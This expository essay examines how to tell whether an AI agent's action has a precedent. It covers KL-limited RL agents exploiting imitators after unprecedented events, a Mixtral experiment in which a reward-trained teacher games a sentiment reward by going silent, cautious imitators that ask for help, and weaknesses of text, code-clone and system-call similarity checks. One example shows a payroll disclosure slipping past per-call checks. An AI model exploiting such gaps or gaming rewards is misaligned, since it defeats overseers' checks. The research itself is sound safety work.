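where $x$ ranges over sequences of actions, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\xi$ is the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If an agent always follows a course of action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy gives that course no chance at all, the divergence is infinite.

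This makes KL divergence a sensible penalty if the base policy is the trusted person's own policy. Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because a reward-maximising agent with a limit on that distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, however strange they are.

An imitator, however, only approximates the trusted person. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, the imitator presses it one time in 1,000, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitator. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

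Cohen and colleagues show how an optimising agent could exploit this gap. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that averages over all computable models of the person, giving shorter programs more weight. For each model $\nu$ of the person, they construct another that matches $\nu$ until event $E$ happens and then follows a policy with nearly maximal reward. The second model's program is longer by roughly $K(E)$ bits plus the length of a description of the policy. The two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data about the person cannot distinguish them. After $E$, the imitator must still assign some probability to the person having switched to maximising reward.

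Their Theorem 1 turns this into a bound on the divergence. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function and $h$ the history, and let $v$ be any value below the best achievable. If an unprecedented event $E$ occurs, some policy achieves more than $v$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) \quad \text{bits}.$$

(The printed theorem divides this sum by $\log 2$, but the proof supports the simpler form in bits.) The constant $d$ covers a search procedure and a few other instructions. If the utility is the sum of the rewards, $K(U)$ is very small. The last term covers the number that determines when the search stops. The choice of $v$ is free, so this number can be a round one. If the history has a probability near $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, specifying the exponent takes about 20 bits and gets $v$ within a factor of two of the best value. Greater precision takes more bits.

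This bound covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime. If the total is 60 bits and the agent takes a million actions, the average is 0.00006 bits per action, so a limit that looks strict for each action might permit a complete change of behaviour. The agent can also imitate people until the event occurs, which uses none of the total, and still have all of it available afterwards.

More data about people does not change the formula. It can help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. By Proposition 2, the description length of the simplest such event grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof again uses clock events. After a billion steps, for example, step $10^{100}$ has not yet come, and its description is still short.

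That proof does not show that a simple unprecedented event will happen soon, and an event at step $10^{100}$ is of no practical concern. To argue that such events will happen soon, Cohen and colleagues appeal to experience with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but still keep meeting road conditions without precedent. Theorem 1 also proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it. Whether the policy is dangerous depends on whether nearly maximal reward requires something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal.

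Both proofs use a model that matches the truth until $E$ and then changes, but a simple event has opposite effects in the two cases. The pessimistic agent considers the worst case, so a simple event gives more weight to the model in which rewards stop and makes the agent more likely to avoid causing the event. The Bayesian imitator averages over models, so a simple event gives more weight to the model in which the person starts maximising reward. An agent with a KL limit can then copy that behaviour with less divergence from the imitator. The agent doesn't have to cause the event, which could be a calendar date that a rule checking only whether each action is new would not flag.

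### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that they then considered nearly state of the art. They had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, with the base model writing the student's lines and an agent trained by reinforcement learning writing the teacher's. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

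The base policy for the teacher was also Mixtral. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, and designed the policy network to stay within it. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the agent found a very rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, then discarded one of the four because it learned to earn much less reward than the others.

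With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget near the start, and continuing the silence after that used little more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to switch the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move towards silence.

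A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to settle on behaviour that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but was more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

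They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations. It preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time. It judged the base model more complex or unpredictable in 96% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 71% with the 10-nat teacher. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty replies remained about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. The teacher behaved no better even though the average divergence per token had fallen, so the researchers recommend that developers watch the total divergence.

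This is good evidence that an optimiser can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It is much weaker evidence about unprecedented events, because the experiment did not include one for the agent to wait for. The experiment also did not confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general. The silence probably earned the maximum reward, but that is not why it was simple. In the conference version of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

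### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. The new imitator keeps a list of the most probable models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any model on the list gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

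Suppose one listed model assigns a 60% probability to a clerk deleting a folder and 40% to the clerk moving it, while another assigns 10% and 90%. The imitator deletes the folder with probability 10%, moves it with probability 40%, and asks the clerk with probability 50%. If the models agreed exactly, the imitator would never ask.

A model is on the list if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all models at least as probable, including itself. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model stays on the list forever. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. So if an agent's KL divergence from this imitator is within some limit, its KL divergence from the demonstrator is within the same limit.

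A model in which the clerk changes after some simple event does much less harm here. It can lower the imitator's probability for an action but never raise it, so at worst it makes the imitator ask a question. The guarantee also holds for all events at once and no longer depends on an event's description length. But it still depends on the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and therefore on the programming language. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below that weight. They admit that someone will have to estimate the weight, since designers who knew the demonstrator's policy would not need to imitate it.

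A simulated travel agency that chooses restaurants for three fussy clients illustrates the method. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching her tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 possible models of the employee who knows those tastes. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which should bring a request. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. This is encouraging, but the list of possible models was finite and included the true one.

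In general, the proofs show that the sum over all time of the cube of the asking probability is finite. The probability must therefore approach zero, but the number of questions may grow without limit. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would meet this condition and still produce about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

Nobody can run the general version, because it would have to weigh too many models, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base policy for a language model. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the list, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant possibilities. If every model in the collection failed to distinguish the archive from the temporary folders, they would all agree about `rm -r /srv/archive/2019`,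 and the agent would not ask.

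## How can a text have a precedent when every long string is new?

Suppose the firm also lets its agent write emails. The tokens in which a language model writes are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence, is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be $10^{20}$ sensible strings, and a log of a million emails could contain at most one in a hundred trillion of them. A rule that accepts only exact matches would therefore flag almost every message longer than a few words.

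Long strings do recur when people copy them, as with legal notices. For example, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that the open model Pythia-12B had written a 64-token passage from a software licence, and that passage occurs about 45,000 times in its training data. For most other messages, the firm needs a looser criterion that lets a new string match an old one. Any such criterion ignores some differences between strings, and some of those differences may matter.

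### Tokens are already an encoding

Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which splits a large collection of text into bytes and then repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Broken Tokens?*). The tokenizer, the program that converts text to tokens, applies these merges in the same order to any text, so it always gives a string the same canonical tokenization. But other token sequences can spell the same string. "Cat" might be one token, "c" followed by "at", or three single-letter tokens, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

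Models sometimes produce these alternatives. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short texts, repeating each request 100 times. One model translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into exactly the same German twice, using first 26 tokens and then 28. If a log stored token sequences, the second translation would be unprecedented, even though no reader could tell it from the first.

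The firm can solve this problem by comparing characters, or by running every message through the tokenizer again. But the tokenizer still matters if a rule measures length in tokens. Chatzi and colleagues cite a finding that models need more tokens to express similar content in minority languages than in English. Five tokens then cover less text, so a rule that looks for familiar runs of five tokens would probably be laxer in those languages if the logs were equally large.

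### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The firm could treat an email as familiar if most of its n-grams occur in the log. Suppose the log contains "Please send the signed contract to Dana by Friday," and the agent proposes "Could Dana have the signed agreement before the weekend?" These emails make practically the same request, but they share no run of three words, so a rule based on three-word runs would wrongly treat the second as unfamiliar.

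The share of new n-grams also depends heavily on $n$. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, the log contains only "hello" and "world", and the new string is "lloyd". One of its five letters is new, as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its four-letter runs.

In 2021, McCoy and colleagues used a set of tests called RAVEN to compare the output of small language models with the models' 40 gigabytes of training text. According to Merrill and colleagues, McCoy's team found that only 2–3% of the models' two-token runs were new, compared with 6% in human text, but that the models' longer runs were new more often than people's. Merrill and colleagues later built a search tool, Rusty-DAWG, for the Pile, Pythia's training set of 334 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and email. They found the opposite in Pythia, whose runs of up to four tokens were new slightly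 more often than people's and whose longer runs were new less often.

The human text in this comparison consisted of Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. Text held out from the Pile made a poor baseline, because a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. When the researchers made Pythia's word choice less random, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%.

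In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) used runs of four, five and six tokens, because shorter runs are almost never new and longer ones almost always are. They looked at short stories by OLMo-7B-Instruct, another open model, and at reference solutions to practical puzzles about using household objects. OLMo was trained on a collection called Dolma.

| Text | Compared with | Length of run in tokens | Share of runs that are new |
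|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B's output | The Pile | 2, 10, 100 | 8%, 93%, 99% |
| Later human text | The Pile | 2, 10, 100 | 5%, 98%, 100% |
| OLMo's stories | OLMo's training data | 4, 5, 6 | 17.1%, 42.2%, 68.0% |
| Puzzle solutions | Dolma | 4, 5, 6 | 35.9%, 60.1%, 80.3% |
| The same solutions | The Pile | 4, 5, 6 | 48.2%, 74.8%, 90.5% |

Lengthening each run by two tokens quadruples the share of new runs in the same stories. If the firm blocked any message in which more than half the runs were new, it would allow OLMo's average story when runs are five tokens long and block it when they are six.

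*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) averages over runs of 5 to 12 words instead of relying on a single length. Its measure also ignores capital letters and strips punctuation from both ends of each word, so "Dana has signed the contract." and "Dana has signed the contract?" count as identical, although a buyer could take only the first as assurance that the deal is done.

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined whether readers notice this sort of novelty. They had 26 professional writers study passages by people and language models, including fiction from the *New Yorker*. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of whether an expression made sense alone, fitted its context and seemed novel. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. The researchers measured n-gram novelty against training collections of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. For each word,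 they took the longest run of words just before it that occurred in the collection and checked how often the word followed that run, so $n$ varied.

The two kinds of novelty were related. When n-gram novelty rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer found an expression creative roughly doubled. But in about 91% of the ratings in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, the writer did not classify the expression as creative. This is less surprising given that writers called an expression novel in only 7% of all ratings. The mismatches in the other direction seem to me more informative. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words, but one writer admired how it showed a narrator's emotional distance.

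This study suggests that an n-gram rule would flag many expressions that readers find unremarkable. It looked at creativity rather than danger, so the firm can't use it to estimate how many harmful emails such a rule would miss.

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives a word, may not be a better guide to novelty. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compares surprisal with ratings of how novel metaphors are. For Pythia-70M, a very small model, the correlation reached 0.62 early in training but fell to 0.46 after 15 billion tokens. The words' rarity in the training data correlated with the ratings at 0.63 throughout most of training.

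### Small edits and templates

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It copes well with typing errors. But "Please send the signed contract to Dan by Friday." is one deletion away from the approved email about Dana. If Dana is the firm's lawyer and Dan works for a competitor, the rule wrongly treats the two emails as the same. Saakyan and colleagues used a related measure to match phrases picked out by models with those picked out by writers, and accepted any pair that was at least 90% similar. The two emails are 99% similar on that measure.

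The firm can't fix this by adjusting the threshold. The request about the weekend is more than twenty edits from the approved email, so any threshold that allows it also allows the contract to go to Dan.

A template fixes some words and leaves slots for the rest, as in "Please pay SUPPLIER the sum of AMOUNT by DATE." The forty approved deletions of temporary folders fit a template too, with a slot for the folder's name. Templates make the number of strings manageable, since with 50 suppliers, 1,000 amounts and 30 dates, the payment template covers 1.5 million emails. But it also groups "Please pay Halvorsen the sum of £120 by Friday" with "Please pay Halvorsen the sum of £120,000 by Friday."

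The firm could limit the amount to the largest payment anyone has approved, and the supplier to companies the firm has paid before. This means choosing a separate similarity rule for each slot, which is feasible for amounts and dates. But a slot for the reason for the payment could hold any text, so the firm would need a way to compare texts.

### Paraphrase and mutual entailment

Under a rule that compared meanings, both requests about Dana's contract could count as the same. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, argue that text is not new if it only restates the training data in other words. They compared the output of small open models with the models' entire training data, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent meaning. The models drew on their training data over much longer passages than n-gram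 studies had reported.

Another test for paraphrase uses entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and under this test, two sentences that entail each other count as having the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a way to group a language model's answers by this test. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to identify answers that a model makes up arbitrarily. A model that gives answers with many different meanings to the same question is probably guessing.

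The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Take the answers one at a time, and have a language model judge whether each answer and the first member of an existing cluster entail each other, given the question.
3. Add the answer to the cluster if they do. If it matches no cluster, start a new one.
4. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings.

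If $P(c)$ is the probability of cluster $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c).$$

In the simplest version, $P(c)$ is just the fraction of answers in the cluster.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent's model gives five answers: "On Friday", "The parcel will arrive on Friday", "You'll have it on Friday", "On Friday afternoon" and "On Monday". The first answer starts a cluster and the next two join it. "On Friday afternoon" entails "On Friday", but not the other way round, so it starts a second cluster, and "On Monday" starts a third.

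| What counts as the same answer | Cluster sizes | Entropy (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| The same string | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| Mutual entailment | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| The same day | 4, 1 | 0.50 |

A reader who only wants to know the day would prefer the last row, but one who has to be home to sign for the parcel might not.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, semantic entropy scored a correct answer better than a wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the entropy of the exact token sequences. This is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps to detect guesses. It is only indirect evidence about precedents, because the researchers compared answers to the same question, and the method misses wrong answers that a model gives every time.

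They also report a case where the clusters were too fine. They asked the model when a television service had launched, and the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters and so treated the model as uncertain. The same thing could happen with the emails "We paid your invoice in March" and "We paid your invoice on 3 March." Mutual entailment separates them, although either would satisfy a supplier who only wants to know whether the firm has paid.

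For facts in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule: two answers match if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. Under this rule, the two emails about March would match, but so would "We have paid invoice 4471" and "We have paid invoice 4471 and sent the supplier your home address", because the second entails the first.

The looser rule can also make the clusters depend on the order of the answers. If "On Friday" comes first, "On Friday morning" and "On Friday afternoon" can both join it. If "On Friday morning" comes first, "On Friday" joins it but "On Friday afternoon" has to start a new cluster. For strict mutual entailment, *HEDGE* (2025) avoids some of this dependence by merging clusters that are connected by a chain of matches, with a filter for contradictions. But chains can join answers that don't match each other directly.

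Later critics have mostly attacked the comparison itself. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) gave standard entailment models 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France. The average similarity was only 0.29. This problem may affect the main results of Farquhar and colleagues less, since for those results they used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment and found that it agreed well with people.

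Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison model on the principle that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing and no incorrect answer means the same as a correct one. The model improved existing methods in 120 of 126 tests. But the principle applies only to questions with a single correct answer, and most emails don't have just one correct reply. Two replies to a complaint can both be acceptable even though one offers a refund and the other an apology.

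Extra details cause similar trouble. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes answers that all correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, though some added invented facts about it. Grouping the answers by mutual entailment produced so many groups that the entropy was close to its maximum. The solution was to extract the short answer from each and compare only those. This is sensible for a quiz, but in an email the extra details might matter, for example if they include the customer's home address.

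*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that mutual entailment, a test used to cluster answers by meaning, agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for language models that cluster answers to short factual questions, with most errors involving long-winded refusals. These figures measure accuracy only if there is a right way to group the answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), which clusters medical answers, acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. This ambiguity is acceptable for a rough measure of uncertainty, but whether a rule blocks an action could depend on which grouping the firm chose.

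### One meaning, different acts

Even a perfect test of whether two emails mean the same thing would not show the firm whether they do the same thing. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in the 1950s that people perform acts by speaking, such as promising, warning or ordering. These are now called speech acts. "I will be at your house at nine tonight" is a promise if the firm sends it to a customer with a broken boiler, but it could be a threat if sent to a former employee who has asked to be left alone.

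The firm could therefore look for precedents by speech act. This criterion is far too coarse on its own. "Please send me the lunch menu" and "Please send me your password" are both requests, so one approved request in the log would make every other request count as familiar. The speech act is also hard to identify from the wording, since "Could you send the menu?" has the form of a question but is usually a request.

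Even a rule that checks both the meaning and the speech act needs facts that are not in the text. One is who receives it. "The merger closes on Friday" is a routine update when the firm's lawyer receives it, but a leak when a share trader does. Another is timing, since "We accept your offer" normally makes a contract only if the offer is still open. The sender's authority matters too. A records manager who writes "You may delete the 2019 archive" gives permission, but a temporary clerk who writes the same sentence does not, even if the reader then deletes the archive. What Anscombe's man at the pump was doing depended on his circumstances in the same way.

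The firm could record the recipient, the time and the sender's role with each message. As with commands, though, every added feature leaves more combinations without a precedent. With 100 kinds of message, 500 recipients and three roles, there are 150,000 combinations, so a log of 10,000 emails can cover at most 7% of them, even ignoring time. The firm would have to group recipients, perhaps into colleagues, customers, suppliers and strangers, and then decide whether a supplier who is suing it belongs with the other suppliers.

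It would also need to record the message the agent is answering. Farquhar and colleagues include the question when they test for entailment, because "Paris" alone does not mean that Paris is the capital of France. The shortest emails also depend on the message they answer, and they are the most likely to have an exact match. "Yes, go ahead" might appear in the log a hundred times, always in reply to someone asking to book a meeting room. If the agent sends it to someone asking whether to transfer £90,000 to a new account, a rule that compares only the text will count a hundred precedents.

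## When do two programs or chains of tool calls count as the same action?

A script will normally do the same thing on two identical machines, whereas the effect of an email depends on who reads it. The firm can therefore find precedents more easily for code than for text when two scripts look alike. When they look different, it can be very hard to tell whether they do the same thing, and no program can tell in every case.

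### Two scripts that delete one folder

Suppose this time that a clerk has already approved a script that deletes the 2019 archive:

```
folder=/srv/archive/2019
rm -r "$folder"
```

The agent now proposes another script:

```
# Clear out old files
target=/srv/archive/2019
find "$target" -delete
```

Two different scripts can each delete the same folder and everything in it. Whether the first is a precedent for the second depends on which differences between them matter under the rule for counting actions as the same.

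The two scripts differ as strings of characters. The firm could reduce each one to a canonical form, a standard version in which trivial differences disappear, and then look for exact matches. For example, a program could strip out comments and surplus spaces and rename the variables `v1`, `v2` and so on. It would have to parse the script first, since one extra space can make `rm` delete two folders instead of one. The lines that name the folder would then match, but `rm -r "$v1"` and `find "$v1" -delete` would not.

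The firm could also compare syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together. Both trees have an assignment followed by a command with two arguments, so the scripts match if the rule compares only the trees' shapes. But then the first script also matches one that runs `ls -l "$folder"`, which only lists the folder's contents.

Programmers who search for duplicated code call similar fragments clones. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) quotes definitions of four types. Type-1 clones differ only in spacing, layout and comments. Type-2 clones may also differ in names and literal values, such as numbers and file paths. Type-3 clones have some statements added, changed or removed. Type-4 clones look different but implement the same functionality.

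| What the rule compares | What it ignores | Do the two scripts match? | What else would match the first script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Nothing | No | Only an exact copy |
| Canonical formatting (Type-1) | Comments, spacing and layout | No | The same script with a comment added |
| Code with renamed variables | Variable names as well | No | The same script with `folder` renamed `x` |
| Type-2 clones | All names and literal values | No | A script that deletes `/tmp/build-0411` |
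| Shape of the syntax tree | Every word | Yes | A script that lists the folder |
| Type-3 clones | Some of the statements | Depends on the threshold | A script that also emails the payroll to a stranger |
| Input and output (one reading of Type-4) | Everything except what the script reads and prints | Yes | A script that does nothing |
| Effects on the machine (another reading of Type-4) | How the script produces them | Yes, in ordinary conditions | A Python program that deletes the same folder |

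The scripts match reliably only when the rule compares what they do. Comparing input and output is not enough, because neither script normally reads or prints anything. Their effects on the machine are ordinarily the same, but if a file is write-protected and the scripts run in an interactive terminal, `rm -r` prompts for confirmation before deleting it and `find` does not.

Type-2 clone matching is a poor guide to precedent because it ignores differences in literal values. Someone looking for duplicated code has good reason to ignore a file path, but the path is the main difference between clearing a temporary folder and destroying the firm's records.

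Type-3 needs a similarity threshold, and *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) notes that researchers may disagree about where to set it. In one common scheme, described in *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025), clones are "moderately" Type-3 if their similarity is at least 0.5 and below 0.7. Below 0.5, the scheme no longer separates Type-3 from Type-4. After renaming, the two scripts share one line out of two, so their similarity is 0.5. If the second script also printed "Done", they would share one line out of three and fall below 0.5.

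Researchers have had trouble even labelling examples of Type-4. BigCloneBench contains more than eight million pairs of Java methods labelled as clones. Its judges marked whether each individual method performed a task such as copying a file, even if it also did unrelated things. Two methods then counted as clones if they shared a task. From a sample of 406 pairs with low textual similarity, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that 93.9% of such pairs do not have similar functionality. They think this could affect the results of 128 of the 179 papers they reviewed. The firm would make the same mistake if it counted an approved clean-up script as a precedent for one that cleans up and then emails the payroll to a stranger.

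### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better labels would not give the firm a perfect test for Type-4 clones. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. "Does the same as the approved script" and "deletes something from the archive" are both properties of this kind. The theorem does not apply to "contains the letters `rm`", which concerns the program's text.

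To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker that could tell whether any two programs have the same effects. Let $R$ be the approved script. For any program $P$, write a new script $Q_P$ that first runs $P$ where it cannot change anything else, throws away its output, and then deletes the archive folder. If $P$ finishes, $Q_P$ has the same lasting effects as $R$. If $P$ runs forever, $Q_P$ never reaches the deletion. So

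$$\text{same}(Q_P, R) = \text{yes} \iff P \text{ finishes}.$$

The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle one could run a program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states.

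Despite the theorem, a checker used for a blocking rule can still correctly answer "same" or "different" for many pairs of programs and "don't know" for the rest. If the firm treats "don't know" as unprecedented, the checker will never supply a false precedent, but the clerks will have to look at some scripts that are equivalent to approved ones.

### Ways to compare programs in practice

The firm could test two scripts by running both on sample folders and comparing what remains. This can show that the scripts differ, but not that they always agree, since the difference may appear only in a case nobody tried. Samples without write-protected files would not reveal the difference between `rm` and `find`. A program whose only input is a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Bad tests can also reject good programs. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, OpenAI stopped evaluating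 models on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, partly because some of its tests rejected correct solutions.

Another option is to restrict the language. If the agent can only write lists of instructions such as "delete this folder" and "move this file there", with no loops, every script finishes, and a checker can work out which files would remain. But the agent cannot do anything the language has no instruction for. If the firm adds an instruction that runs any shell command, the original problem returns.

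Many agents now act through structured tool calls, a milder restriction. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as `delete_folder`, with named arguments of fixed types. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives each tool a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The firm can easily put a call such as `delete_folder(path="/srv/archive/2019", recursive=true)` in canonical form by sorting the arguments, and it can compare each argument by a separate rule, as with the slots in an email template.

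Tool arguments that can hold any text are as hard to compare as free-text slots, and different tools may have the same effect. The path in a delete call is also only a name, so the same call might delete different files next year if someone has restored the folder and put new documents in it.

The firm could instead run a script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the machine, and record which files it changes. This comes closest to comparing effects. But the record covers only one run, and the sandbox may differ from the real machine in important ways, such as which backups exist. A sandbox also can't show what a person will do after reading an email. And someone must choose what to record, because a complete record would be so detailed that no two runs would match.

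### Normal behaviour as a sequence of system calls

Computer security researchers faced this choice in the 1990s. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the order of these calls and ignored their arguments, their timing and everything the program did between them. They expected the complete sequence of calls to be new on almost any run, but short stretches of it were very consistent.

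Their method slides a window along the sequence and records which calls follow which, and at what distance. They illustrate it with eight calls and a window of four:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

Here `mmap` maps a file or other data into memory, and `getrlimit` looks up a limit on resources. If a later run has `open` in place of the fourth call, four pairs of calls fail to match the record. For instance, `open` never followed `open` directly before. With $L$ calls and a lookahead of $k$, the number of pairs to check is

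$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right),$$

which is 18 here, so 22% of the pairs are new. The verdict would look quite different if the rule compared whole runs of four calls. The altered sequence contains five such runs, and four of them, or 80%, are not in the original.

Forrest and colleagues tested the method on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal uses, and `sendmail` made over 1.5 million system calls in response. With a window of six, the record had only about 1,500 entries. Other ordinary programs, such as those that list or transfer files, differed from this record in about 5–32% of comparisons.

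They also recorded four kinds of successful attack, three on `sendmail` and one on a printing program that they compared with its own record. The mismatches ranged from 0.3% to 4.2%. A forwarding loop, in which two harmless mail settings keep sending a message back and forth, produced a 1.8% mismatch. A threshold low enough to catch every attack would flag the loop too. The loop was a fault that needed fixing, but flagging it shows that the method measures how unusual a run is rather than how malicious.

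Since the method ignores arguments, running `rm -r` on a temporary folder would look much the same as running it on an archive folder with the same structure. More generally, two actions can have similar coarse traces even when only one of them is harmful.

The record also depends on the site where the program runs. In a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) compared records of the same printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of New Mexico. Only 29% of the distinct sequences at MIT also occurred at New Mexico. They saw this diversity as an advantage, because an attack that looks normal at one site may stand out at another, but it is a drawback for a firm that wants to borrow another firm's precedent log.

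Their later system, pH, slowed a program down according to how many unusual calls it had already made, rather than just allowing or blocking it. This is sensible when the detector is imperfect, but delaying an irreversible deletion helps only if someone notices in time.

### How long is one action?

Even with a good description of each call, the firm must decide how many calls make up one action. Philosophers who treat small actions as parts of larger ones face a similar choice. *TraceAegis* treats an action as something like a single tool call, which the agent chooses based on the history so far. The unit could also be as short as a token for a language model, and it might be as long as a day's work by several agents for the firm.

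Suppose the agent reads the payroll file every month to prepare payslips and often emails a contractor about office repairs. One day it reads the payroll file and then emails its contents to the contractor.

| Unit of action | What the rule looks up | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Each piece of text in the two calls | Hundreds |
| Single call | Reading the payroll file | 24 |
| Single call | Emailing the contractor | 60 |
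| Chain of calls | Reading the payroll file, then emailing its contents to the contractor | None |
| Session | Everything the agent did between the user's request and its final reply | None |

A rule that checks one call at a time will allow both steps if it compares only the tool, the file and the recipient, because the disclosure is new only as a chain. But checking whole sessions would flag almost all of them, since few sessions repeat exactly. Like splitting a class, lengthening the unit can only add novelties, because any chain that contains an unprecedented call is itself unprecedented.

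The number of possible chains also grows quickly with their length. With 50 kinds of call, there are 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 triples. A log of 200 consecutive calls contains at most 199 different adjacent pairs, so at least 92% of the possible pairs have no precedent in it. The important calls may also not be adjacent. If the agent searches for the contractor's address and checks a calendar between reading the payroll and sending the email, a rule based only on adjacent pairs will not detect the combination.

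Order alone is not a good criterion either. The agent might read the payroll to prepare payslips and then email the contractor about a broken door. The two calls disclose the payroll only if information from the file went into the email. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents each session as a graph and links two calls if text from the result of one appears in the arguments of the other. This is only a rough test of whether information passed between them, but it can distinguish the payroll disclosure from the email about the door.

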